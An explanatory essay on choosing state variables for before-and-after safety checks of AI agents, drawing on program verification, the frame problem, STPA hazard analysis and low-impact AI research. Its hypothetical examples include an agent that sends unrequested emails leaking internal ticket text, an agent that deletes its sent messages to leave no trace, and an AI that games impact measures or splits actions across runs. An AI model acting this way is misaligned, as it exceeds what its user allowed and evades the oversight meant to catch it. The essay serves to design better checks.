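# Choosing the state variables for before-and-after safety specifications of AI agents

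## What a before-and-after specification says and what it leaves out

A before-and-after specification is a condition on the state of an AI agent's environment just before the agent starts work and its state just after the agent stops. A checking program compares the two states and accepts or rejects the run. An AI agent here means a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar, a mailbox or a database. Testers like this form of check because an agent's report that it finished the job is weak evidence, and two agents can reach the same good result through different sequences of calls.

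Before-and-after specifications come from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. A programmer gives each procedure a precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. Agents don't quite fit this scheme. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) contrasts classical specifications, which relate inputs to outputs, with agents, which work on an environment over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Its contracts therefore grade the whole sequence of steps and add limits on time, tool calls and cost. A before-and-after specification describes only the start and end of the sequence. This keeps it short and leaves the agent's method unrestricted, and everything it requires depends on how its author describes those two points.

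### A cancelled meeting

For example, an office assistant agent might have access to a calendar, an email account and a ticket system that lists the company's open jobs and faults. Its user holds a weekly planning meeting at 10:00 and asks the agent to cancel the one on 12 March. The invitees include two people from a client firm.

The agent could delete the 12 March occurrence and stop (run A), or it could delete the same occurrence and then email the two outside guests an explanation partly copied from an internal ticket about a product fault (run B). The user did not ask for that email and would not have approved it. The email is a *side effect*, meaning a change the agent causes beyond the one its user requested.

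Before either run, a reviewer wrote a specification in terms of event titles and times. After a run, the planning meeting on 12 March must be gone, and every other event must have the same title and time as before.

| | Before | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting, 12 March, 10:00 | on the calendar | gone | gone |
| Titles and times of all other events | as scheduled | same | same |
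| Email to the outside guests | none | none | one message |

The specification covers only the top two rows, so both runs pass even though it is as strict as possible about titles and times.

### States, variables and fibers

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) defines a state as a description of a system at one point in time, which can be more or less detailed. It builds states from features that each take several values, and treats the choice of features as an important part of designing the problem. Its example, an office robot that fetches mail and coffee, has six features: the robot's location (five places), the tidiness of a laboratory (five grades), and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. Together these allow 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. A robot that spills half the coffee in the hallway finishes in the same state as one that spills none, because no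 feature records spills. Adding a yes-or-no feature for spills would distinguish the two outcomes but double the number of states to 800, so designers have to limit how many features they add.

For an agent, a *state variable* is a named quantity whose value describes one aspect of the environment, such as the attendees of a meeting. The *state model* is the full list of variables with their possible values. The *pre-state*, s, is the environment just before the agent starts, and the *post-state*, s′, is the environment just after it stops. Both are full states: they include everything about the office, whether or not anyone thought to write it down. The *abstraction function*, α, takes a full state and returns the values of the modelled variables. The specification itself is a relation φ between two sets of such values, and a run passes exactly when

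φ(α(s), α(s′)) is true.

In the reviewer's case, α returns the list of titles and times and discards everything else about the office. If E is the list before the run and E′ is the list after it, then φ(E, E′) requires E to contain the entry "planning, 12 March, 10:00" and E′ to be E without that entry.

Someone has to program the abstraction function. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a specification language, Agent-C, whose conditions can refer to the current state of a tool. An interface called a state-projection map fetches the relevant parts of that state for each condition, and the condition can use only what the map fetches.

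The *fiber* of a set of modelled values v is the set of all full states that α maps to it:

α⁻¹(v) = { s : α(s) = v }.

The fiber of the reviewer's E′ is very large. It contains the post-states of run A and run B, as well as states in which the agent closed every open ticket, emptied the mailbox, struck half the attendees from the budget review, or made the calendar public. *Unmodelled state* is everything that can vary within a fiber while all modelled variables stay the same. A side effect is unverified when it moves the environment only within a fiber, because it changes no modelled variable.

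*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a framework for enforcing agreements on agents, links the world to its description with a relation, which is looser than a function. For example, a recorded upper limit on spending fits several amounts that a shop may have charged, and one amount fits several valid limits. A function is enough when each variable has only one correct value, as an event's title does.

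### Same values, same verdict

Everything else in the subject leans on a fact whose proof takes two lines:

If α(s′₁) = α(s′₂),
then φ(α(s), α(s′₁)) = φ(α(s), α(s′₂)).

Runs A and B leave the same titles and times, so any relation φ over those variables receives the same inputs for both runs and returns the same verdict. A specification over titles and times that rejects run B must therefore also reject run A, along with every correct cancellation. Passing run B is a *false acceptance*, in which an unsafe outcome is accepted, and rejecting run A is a *false alarm*, in which a safe outcome is rejected. If a fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe outcome, every specification over the chosen variables makes one of these errors.

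The same limit applies to the pre-state, where it is easier to overlook. Suppose a colleague organises the planning meeting and the user only attends. The agent would then overstep by deleting the occurrence for everyone, though an organiser could ask it to do so. Titles and times do not show who organises a meeting, so φ cannot require different behaviour in the two cases.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove the corresponding result for robots in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their robot compresses camera images and sensor readings into a short code, and a safety filter accepts or refuses each proposed action based on that code. In their example, two scenes differ only in where a block sits, and the same push is hazardous in the first scene but harmless in the second. If both scenes get the same code, every possible filter is wrong about at least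 one of them, however well it is trained.

They also distinguish two causes of this blindness. The robot's observation may lack the information, or the compression may drop it. Compressing the same observation differently can fix only the second problem. Both can occur in the office. If the checking program can read the outbox but α discards the contents, the reviewer can repair the specification by rewriting α alone. If the program can't read the outbox, an administrator must first grant it access or set up a log.

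*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a general reason to expect that a cleverer judge, such as a language model that reasons carefully about the modelled values, would do no better than a formula. Heng studies teams of AI agents and shows that a rule for choosing actions can always choose validly if and only if, for every observation, all the worlds consistent with it share at least one valid action. A judge has two actions, accept and reject. Only acceptance is valid for a safe outcome and only rejection is valid for an unsafe one, so when a fiber contains both, neither action is valid for every outcome in it. On such a fiber, a coin toss gives the right verdict with probability one half whichever outcome occurred, and no randomised rule can guarantee a higher probability.

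Heng tested the theorem on tasks in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared parameter, and the last event determines the right answer. A language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see that event. With the event hidden, variants that reasoned longer, took votes or split into roles solved between 12 and 17 tasks, none of them significantly above the chance rate of one in three. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40. The agents in these tests were choosing an answer, but a judge grading a run from only α(s) and α(s′) is in the same position.

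A check can pass even when the recorded state misses something important about the world. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a payment recorded within budget does not show that the service charged no extra fees. They distinguish two requirements. Fidelity requires the recorded state to remain a valid description of the world while the agent works. Adequacy requires every world that an acceptable recorded state describes to be safe. Run B satisfies fidelity, since each title and time on the reviewer's list is correct. It fails adequacy, so measuring the existing variables more carefully would not change the result.

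### The frame problem

A postcondition states what an action brings about. Specification writers also need to state what the action leaves unchanged, which turned out to be surprisingly laborious. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969, while trying to prove in logic that one person could get into a telephone conversation with another. They had axioms for looking up a number and dialling it, but found that they also needed to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the telephone book. Hayes described this difficulty, called the *frame problem*, in general terms in a 1987 passage that *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* quotes. He complained that there ought to be a concise way to say what an action changes without listing everything it does not change, but there seemed to be none.

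*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two formulas. Under the first, an object has colour c after somebody paints it c. Under the second, it has position p after somebody moves it to p. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the formulas imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The example therefore needs two *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. A specification for an office agent with 20 operations and 50 state variables, in which each operation affects two variables, would need 20 × 48 = 960.

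Logicians wanted to replace all these statements with one default rule, the common sense law of inertia, under which we assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. The rule has an open-ended set of exceptions. For instance, moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. Researchers built new logics to express it, and according to the encyclopedia's article, the technical problem is more or less solved.

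The law of inertia rests on the observation that most things stay the same when somebody acts, but whether they do depends on which properties count. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, illustrated this by calling any particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Flicking the switch then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a state model, but the example shows that "nothing else changed" has no meaning until somebody has fixed the list of properties. That list can also divide the world differently from the way the agent does. For example, a specification may count as an outside guest anyone whose email address ends in another company's name, while the agent also treats a contractor with a company address as an outsider. This difference between the specifier's categories and the agent's is an *ontology mismatch*.

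Fodor went further and held that anything could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action. Taking a cup from a cupboard, for example, also moves a spoon lying in the cup. If Fodor is right, no author can be certain that a list of variables is complete. The encyclopedia's article offers the partial reply that people also fail to foresee consequences they had every means of working out, and that a reasoner with limited resources can act sensibly without having considered everything. A specification author can then aim for a list that is good enough for the harms at stake rather than complete, though this leaves open how to find one.

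### Saying that nothing else changes

People who wrote specifications for ordinary software had the same problem. *"And nothing else"* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1993) gave examples of precondition-and-postcondition specifications that grow long, clumsy and hard to change, especially for object-oriented programs where one class inherits from another. The paper attributed this to the lack of a way to state that a procedure changes nothing except what the specification explicitly allows.

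Their remedy, which they revisited in a 1995 journal article, borrows *explanation closure axioms* from AI. Each axiom lists what could have changed a particular variable. For example, if the object's colour is different afterwards, somebody painted it. An author then needs about one axiom per variable, whereas frame axioms require one for nearly every pair of action and variable. Borgida and colleagues also claim that writing the axioms reminds an author of things the specification left out. An author who asks what might change each variable will often notice a forgotten cause, but will not be prompted to notice a forgotten variable, because there is no axiom to write for it.

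Programmers more often meet the idea as a *modifies clause*, a list of the variables that a procedure may change. LARA's *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, a teaching page from a verification group at EPFL in Lausanne, illustrates it with a program that has three variables and a procedure that adds one to y:

```
var x, y, z : int

procedure inc()
  requires y >= 0
  modifies y
  ensures  y = old(y) + 1
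{ y = y + 1 }
```

Here old(y) is the value of y in the pre-state. Suppose another procedure sets y to 0 and x to 2, calls inc, and then asserts that x is still 2. The body of inc shows that the assertion is true, but a verifier reasons about a call from the specification alone. Without the modifies line, it can assume only that y went up by one. It must allow x and z to have any values after the call, so it cannot prove that x is still 2. The specification's writer could add x = old(x) and z = old(z) to the postcondition, but LARA notes that such conditions are long to write and need revising whenever the program gains a variable. The single line "modifies y" has the same meaning and needs no revision.

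The *frame condition* is the part of a specification that says what must not change, and a modifies clause is a compact way to write one. According to the tutorial for OpenJML, a verification tool for Java programs, the tool assumes that a method without this clause may change every memory location in the program. A method with the clause may not assign to any unlisted location, even to write back the value already there. A comparison of pre-state and post-state would allow such a write, because it detects only net differences. The tutorial also notes that a method's author could not list every unchanged variable, because some variables visible to the caller are not visible inside the method. The modifies clause covers those variables too.

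So the protection is broad. It is still protection for locations that the language can name. A Java method that prints a page or sends a message over the network alters the world outside the program's memory, and unless some variable stands for the printer tray or the sent message, the clause has no bearing on it. Within a program this seldom troubles anyone, because the declarations settle what the variables are: x, y and z, and no others. An office has no declarations. When the reviewer writes that nothing changes except the planning meeting on 12 March, the condition amounts to this:

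for every variable v in the state model outside the permitted list, v(s′) = v(s).

Run B satisfies it. The counterpart in agent testing is a *closed-world rule*, which treats any recorded change that the author did not explicitly allow as a violation. It too applies only to recorded changes.

Program verification is better than agent testing at exposing missing frame conditions. If inc lacks a frame condition that other code relies on, a proof fails there, and the programmer gets an error message pointing to the assertion about x. In a check on an agent run, usually nothing downstream relies on the outbox being empty. If the reviewer's specification doesn't mention email, the check passes even when the agent has sent one, and the reviewer finds out only when the client calls.

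The same caution applies to descriptions of an agent's tools. Researchers in AI planning have long represented an action by its required conditions and its effects, first in a system called STRIPS and later in the standard planning language PDDL. *Contract2Tool* (2026) applies this approach to language-model agents. It treats each tool as a transition between states and tries to infer the tool's conditions and effects from observable evidence. Such a description can be accurate but incomplete. For example, many calendar programs email cancellation notices to all invitees when the organiser deletes an event. If a description of the delete operation listed "event removed" as the only effect, it would describe the change to the calendar correctly but omit the emails.

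### Three ways to be incomplete

Run B passed the check because the state model has no variable for email. This is a *missing variable*. To fix it, the reviewer must add one and find a source from which the checking program can read it. Sending an email is also an event more than a lasting condition, so the agent could delete its copy from the sent folder and leave no trace there. The usual solution is to add a *history variable* to the state, which records that something happened. Ciliberto and colleagues do this in their example of an agent that manages investments, whose state includes the messages sent and their recipients.

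A variable can also be present but *unconstrained*. Suppose the reviewer's program does record the attendees of every event, but φ constrains only titles and times. An agent that cancels the 12 March meeting would then pass even if it also removed the client's people from all later meetings. This gap is the easiest to close, because it takes one more line in φ and no new data. The reviewer can even apply the corrected condition to stored states from earlier runs.

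A variable may also be *too coarse*. Suppose the state model describes the weekly meeting by a single variable with the values "intact" and "altered". The user asked for one cancellation, so the specification has to allow "altered", but an agent that deletes the whole series produces the same value. The aspect that matters has a variable, and φ constrains it as tightly as its two values permit, yet the fiber of "altered" contains both the right outcome and a bad one. Recording the set of dates on which the meeting stands would distinguish them. Coarseness causes false alarms as well as false acceptances, and Mootz and colleagues have measured this effect for robots.

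Mathematically, a missing variable is the extreme case of a coarse one, because a variable with only one possible value carries no information. In practice, though, adding a missing variable requires a new source of data, while refining a coarse one requires reading a familiar source in more detail.

A reviewer can locate a fault by computing α for a safe outcome and an unsafe outcome that both passed from the same pre-state. If the values differ, the variables are adequate for that case and φ needs a stronger condition. If the values are the same, no change to φ can help, and the state model needs more variables. Runs A and B have the same titles and times, so the state model must include the list of sent messages, and φ must constrain it. If a reviewer adds the list without changing φ, the list is unconstrained and run B still passes.

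## Listing the variables: starting from harms and working back

In the office example, the reviewer realized only after run B had sent a message that the state model needed a list of sent messages. A specification has to be written before the run it judges, so its author needs another way to identify the variables. An author who starts from harms is more likely to include sent messages, because leaking internal notes to a client is a harm whichever program carries the notes. The obvious shortcut, copying the fields of the calendar database, captures titles, times and attendees but misses the outbox, which belongs to a different program.

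A first draft takes four steps:

1. Name the losses, meaning outcomes that the user or anyone else affected by the agent would not accept.
2. For each loss, describe the condition of the environment that would lead to it.
3. Choose a quantity whose value shows whether the condition holds.
4. Find out whether the checking program can record that quantity before and after a run. If it can't, choose a stand-in that it can record, or write down that the specification does not cover the loss.

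The quantities that remain after the fourth step are the draft's state variables. The question about records comes last because an author who starts with what the logs contain will specify only what is logged, and won't notice a loss that doesn't appear in them.

### Hazard analysis

These steps adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real systems, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes its stages. Analysts define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system, then model which parts control which others. Next, they identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could occur. Thomas writes that this can expose causes such as flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems. Run B's harm came from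 an interaction, since the calendar, the ticket system and the mail server all worked properly, but one agent could both read tickets and send email.

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings, according to the handbook definition reproduced in the Eclipse Foundation's notes on the method. In the office, the system includes everything the agent can change, such as the calendar and the outbox, while the guests belong to the surroundings. An email that quotes the ticket and sits in a guest's inbox is a hazard. The company suffers a loss only if the guest reads it, but the analyst must assume the worst case, in which the guest does. This definition is useful for writing a specification because a mail server can record that an email was delivered, but seldom whether anyone read it.

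The same notes advise analysts not to name a component or a cause when stating a loss. "The agent misuses email" would be a poor choice, since the agent could leak the same text in the description of a calendar invitation. Analysts should also write down any loss they exclude.

Analysts find unsafe control actions by asking, for each action, what could happen if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Analysts focused on side effects can easily forget to ask about failures to act. For example, a guest can be harmed because the agent didn't tell them about a cancellation.

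*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent can list events, update an event and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent's email to colleagues then reveals the appointment, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked correctly.

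In their version of the method, the analyst first lists the direct stakeholders, such as the user, and the indirect ones, such as the other attendees, and asks what each values. From these values, the analyst works out what losses each stakeholder could suffer. For example, a user who values privacy can suffer a leak, and attendees who value timely news can suffer a delay. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss and decides which losses are important enough to address. For the calendar agent, this produces two requirements. Notification emails must leave out private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify all the other attendees whenever it updates an event.

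Doshi and colleagues turn these requirements into rules about data flows and the order of tool calls. For example, one rule requires an email to every attendee directly after each update. They tested the idea on a formal model, using a program to search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and harmless sequences such as rescheduling an event and telling the participants remained possible. The guarantee depends on correct labels, since the rules can stop private data only if it is marked as private.

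A before-and-after specification uses quantities instead of rules about calls, so its author has to translate each requirement into variables. For "Emails must not give private reasons", the variable holds the recipients and text of each message sent.

The checking program should be analysed in the same way as the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool that uses a language model. The hazards it found include a model call that isn't logged, a report that is emailed while validation errors remain, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. From these hazards it derives 21 principles for the analysis the tool writes and 8 for the machinery around the tool. One lesson also applies to an office reviewer. If a message can be sent without a log entry, the state model needs a variable for whether the log covers the whole run.

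### The office example

The table takes the cancelled meeting through the four steps.

| Loss | Condition that leads to it | Quantity that shows it | Can the checking program record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user misses a meeting that should have gone ahead | An event other than the 12 March planning meeting has gone or moved | The dates and times at which each event stands | Yes, from the calendar |
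| A colleague loses a meeting that only they had the right to cancel | The agent has deleted an event that someone else organises | The organiser of each event before the run | Yes, from the calendar |
| A client learns of an internal product fault | Text from a ticket has reached an outside address | The recipients and text of every message sent | Yes, given access to the mail server's log |
| Guests travel to a meeting that isn't happening | An invitee still expects the meeting | What each invitee believes | No. Stand-in: whether a notice reached each invitee's mail server |
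| A product fault stays unrepaired | A ticket is closed although the fault persists | The state of the product and of the ticket | Only the ticket's status |
| The client takes offence | A guest finds a message rude | The guest's opinion | No. The specification does not cover this loss |

The original specification had only the first row. The organiser row adds a variable that the author must read from the pre-state, because a deleted event may no longer show who organised it.

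The row about wasted journeys also raises a question about run A, which sent the guests nothing, so they may turn up on 12 March. Run A is right if the user means to phone them and incomplete otherwise. The author can't tell which from the calendar, but now knows to ask the user, and can then write either "every invitee receives a notice" or "the agent sends no messages" into φ.

The checking program can't inspect the product to see whether a fault has been repaired, but ticket status is an adequate stand-in here. The user asked for nothing that involves tickets, so φ can require their statuses to stay the same. If the agent's job were to close tickets, status would be a much weaker stand-in, because a closed ticket would be the expected result whether or not anyone had repaired the fault.

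### Tying each name to something observable

A row such as "an event has moved" is less precise than it looks, as becomes clear when somebody has to program it. If the agent deletes a meeting and creates another with the same title a week later, has the meeting moved? In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) raises the same kind of problem with airlines, asking whether a cancelled flight is still a flight and whether two planes can fly one heavily used shuttle flight together. Since nobody can answer reliably, he advises against treating "flight" as a basic term. Planes, take-offs and landings are easier to recognise, and an author can define other terms using them.

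His tool for basic terms, which he developed with Pamela Zave, is the *designation*. It pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to:

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y.

The word "genetic" matters, because without it a reader could not tell whether stepmothers count. All other terms need formal definitions that lead back to designated ones. Jackson calls the set of designations a narrow bridge between the world and its description. The fewer and more reliable these basic terms are, the less error enters at the start of the reasoning. In the office, the reviewer might designate "event identifier", "date" and "recipient address", and then define "moved" as the same identifier with a different date. Under that definition, deleting a meeting and creating a copy is clearly not a move, even if the reviewer dislikes that answer.

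A designated term can also add information that a defined term cannot. In Jackson's warehouse example, the *expected* stock is a defined term, calculated from all recorded deliveries and withdrawals, so it contains no information beyond those movements. The *actual* stock is what somebody finds by counting the items on the shelves, and it needs its own designation. "Expected stock equals actual stock" is then a claim about the world, and theft would make it false. Similarly, counting successful calls to the email tool in an agent's log gives only the number of notices that should have arrived. The number that did arrive is a separate quantity, and a full mailbox can make the two differ.

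Confusing the two can be dangerous. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was reaching the electromagnet that operated the valve. Jackson attributes the mistake partly to the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut". A tool's reply that an operation succeeded can similarly mislead a checking program.

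Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, supply a scheme for keeping such quantities apart. They divide the environment's quantities into *monitored* ones, m, which the customer wants the system to measure, and *controlled* ones, c, which the system is there to influence. A quantity can be both. The computer has direct contact only with its *inputs*, i, and its *outputs*, o. Five relations connect them:

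- NAT(m, c) holds when nature and the systems already in place allow those values together.
- REQ(m, c) holds when the customer would accept them.
- IN(m, i) describes how the input devices turn monitored quantities into inputs.
- OUT(o, c) describes how outputs affect the controlled quantities.
- SOF(i, o) describes what the software does.

The software is acceptable if, for all values,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

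In the office, m includes who organises each meeting, and c includes the scheduled date of each meeting and the notices guests have received. The inputs are the text that tools return to the agent, and the outputs are its tool calls. Parnas and Madey count a human user's wishes among the environment's quantities, so "the user asked to cancel 12 March" can be part of the pre-state. Nobody can write down SOF for a language model in advance, so it makes sense to compare the environment with REQ after the run. Parnas and Madey treat their quantities as functions of time, but a before-and-after specification keeps only the values at two moments.

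Under this scheme, an author builds state variables from m and c. A specification over i and o would describe the agent's traffic with its tools, so the agent could satisfy it even while a tool misreported. Often a system can't measure the quantity people care about. Parnas and Madey say the clearest documents usually still use that quantity, even though the system will work out its value from others. The office table therefore has separate columns for the quantity and its record.

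Under their formula, if an input device breaks, IN is false, so the implication holds automatically and any behaviour of the software is acceptable. That is reasonable for software, since a broken sensor is not a software fault. Checkers should not copy it, because a checking program that read an empty list from a broken mail log would pass run B. A requirements handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls for a status attribute on each monitored variable, along with a type, range, precision and unit for each quantity. A status attribute would distinguish "no messages" from "log unavailable", and φ can then be written so that a run does not pass when the log is unavailable.

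### How often benchmarks state checkable requirements

Published tests of agents rarely include a list of conditions. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for tool-using agents and asked whether each one states requirements verifiable from the agent's actions.

| What the benchmark states | Number of benchmarks |
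|---|---|
| No security or safety requirements | 49 |
| Only general goals, with key terms unexplained | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for one particular task | 2 |
| Too little information to classify | 5 |

A typical general goal tells the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without saying what that covers. The five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent all test agents that have a fixed job, such as airline customer service, and a limited set of tools. Of the 25 benchmarks for agents of that kind, the other 20 had no such rules. These figures describe what researchers test, which may differ from what companies require of agents they deploy.

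Requirements that are left unwritten can be contradictory as well as vague. Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rules behind existing benchmarks from their test cases and found that the cases often conflicted. One task in a benchmark for a customer-relations agent requires it to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified. Another task requires it to answer a nearly identical question, so no rule can fit both. An author who writes down a loss and a condition is more likely to notice such a conflict before testing any agent.

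Where verifiable rules exist, simple checks can enforce most of them. Hong and colleagues examined three sets of rules and found that ordinary code could enforce 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. In total, code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74 per cent), and all but five of those needed only simple methods, mostly checks on the details of a tool call. A typical check confirms that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it, and the variables it needs are plain database fields. The rules that code could not enforce concerned things such as tone, invented information and what counts as an explicit request.

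These numbers have two limitations. Language models wrote the medical rules, so the rules may not resemble what a hospital would require. Also, code that can block a bad call can't always detect one afterwards from only the before and after states. For example, a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before cancelling concerns the order of events, which those states may not show.

Hazard analysis can also produce a very long list of requirements. For the medical records assistant, an automated STPA tool produced 5,138 candidates. To keep the study manageable, Hong and colleagues took a random 4 per cent of them, had a model merge similar ones, and sampled again, ending with 38. Random sampling was reasonable for a study of enforceability, but it would be a poor way to draw up a real specification, because it is as likely to drop a rare and serious hazard as a trivial one. Somebody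 has to rank the losses by severity, a step that Doshi and colleagues leave to human judgement.

### Fixing the list by contract

An author can also forget an entire category of loss. A standard list of categories guards against this. One such list comes from Chen (2026), *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, which proposes that insurers price each of an agent's consequential actions before the agent takes it. The insurer and the operator therefore have to agree on what counts as a consequence, so their contract designates certain external components of the state, such as financial ledgers, persistent databases, communications with third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and production systems.

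An action then carries a price if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities for at least one designated component and the agent can't freely and immediately undo the change by itself. Chen calls such actions "side-effect-bearing", even when the user asked for them, as with a payment. The price is the difference in risk between the action and a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes the default in advance so an operator can't choose a convenient one after seeing the price.

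Chen's categories show that none of the office table's six rows covers permissions, so an agent that made the user's calendar public would pass. The reviewer should add the calendar's sharing settings. The "legal commitments" category suggests adding paid room bookings too, because cancelling a meeting may also cancel the booking and incur a fee.

The contract establishes who is responsible for the list, which is useful when something goes wrong, but it doesn't ensure that the list is complete. A change to anything the parties left out carries no penalty. The exception for reversible changes can also allow harm. Suppose the agent makes the calendar public for ten minutes and then private again. The agent can easily restore the setting, but a stranger who read the calendar in the meantime may still remember what was on it.

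Chen proves that an operator can't lower the total price by splitting an action into smaller ones within one unit of account. The price of each step is the increase in a single running total, so the prices add up to the same sum however many steps there are. The proof does not cover actions that an operator spreads over several sessions, companies or proxy agents, which Chen leaves to the drafting of the contract. Before-and-after specifications have the same weakness, because if φ allows one outside email per run, an agent can send ten over ten runs.

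### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the opposite strategy. They argue that nobody could define the harmful effects of an extremely powerful AI in advance. So they suggest choosing a vast number of variables with no special connection to harm, because they think an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions or billions of variables, and call the approach "twenty billion questions".

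For each possible world w, let V_w be the vector of values that all these variables take. Two worlds count as equivalent when their vectors are equal, so each group of equivalent worlds is a fiber. Let X be the event that the AI starts up and ¬X the event that it never does. The AI's impact is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

the largest difference that its existence makes to the probability of any one vector. With a single yes-or-no variable, such as whether the Shanghai index rises tomorrow, a probability of 0.52 with the AI and 0.50 without it gives R = 0.02. The AI then maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task and the number μ sets how heavily impact counts.

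Precision matters little in this scheme because the variables only have to sort worlds into groups. Armstrong and Levinstein would accept defining the closing number in Shanghai as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange the wire might carry noise, but the definition sorts worlds with the AI and worlds without it in the same way, so the comparison still works. Jackson would reject the wire as a designation for the index, and rightly for his purposes, because his readers want to draw conclusions about the thing named, which nobody wants to do here. Nobody needs to measure the variables either, because the AI estimates R from its own predictions.

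The number of variables matters because each new one multiplies the number of possible vectors. A hundred yes-or-no variables allow 2¹⁰⁰ vectors, about 10³⁰, and a plan with a large hidden impact has to leave all hundred variables undisturbed.

That multiplication requires variables that vary separately. If a thousand share prices all rise and fall with the market, tracking them rules out few more plans than tracking the market index alone, so Armstrong and Levinstein ask for variables as broad and diverse as possible. A variable can also depend too directly on X. The AI's own electricity consumption differs whenever it runs, so including it would make R large even for a harmless AI. Armstrong and Levinstein would accept the electricity consumption of a whole county if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation.

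The AI's control over the variables is the more serious threat. An AI that had already taken over the world could set every variable to its expected value and keep R low. Armstrong and Levinstein admit this, and say the penalty has to stop the AI before it begins sweeping changes. An office agent that can delete messages from its own sent folder needs far less power to manipulate a variable in this way.

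The formula works poorly with many variables. With thirty independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way without the AI, every vector has probability 2⁻³⁰. If the AI forces one variable to "yes", half the vectors double in probability and the other half become impossible, but each probability changes by only 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Forcing twenty variables still gives an R of only about 0.001. R approaches 1 only when the AI makes one particular vector nearly certain. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work. One standard alternative, half the sum of the absolute differences, gives 0.5 for one forced variable and almost 1 for twenty.

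*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells an objection to choosing variables without regard to value. Suppose an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to reflect what matters to people. Someone who writes a long list of variables must therefore still decide which losses matter, though the long list may make a wrong answer less harmful.

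The scheme can't carry over directly to a before-and-after specification. The air pressure in Dhaka changes between s and s′ whatever the agent does, and separating the agent's effect from the weather's requires predicting what would have happened without the agent. But a modest version would work inside a company's own systems, where many quantities don't change unless somebody acts. The checking program could count the records in every database table and compute a checksum for every file, a short code that almost always changes when the contents do. Run B would have raised the count of sent messages by one. Such variables can't show whether a change was harmful, but the reviewer can use them to decide where to look, including in places that no row of the table covers.

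### Can any list be enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a finite list of variables can ever support a claim of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case that it can. It proposes that AI systems carry a quantitative guarantee with three ingredients: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The paper argues that the world's complexity doesn't rule this out, because the model only has to cover the effects relevant to the specification, in enough detail to express it.

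This is a sound reply about prediction. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. But the reply does less to show that the list of variables is complete, because "relevant to the specification" takes the specification as given. A model that predicted titles and times perfectly would satisfy the condition for the reviewer's original specification, and a verifier could then prove that run B meets that specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how to discount a guarantee for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the guarantee holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps. This discount accounts for errors about effects that the specification mentions, but not for harms that its writers forgot to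 include.

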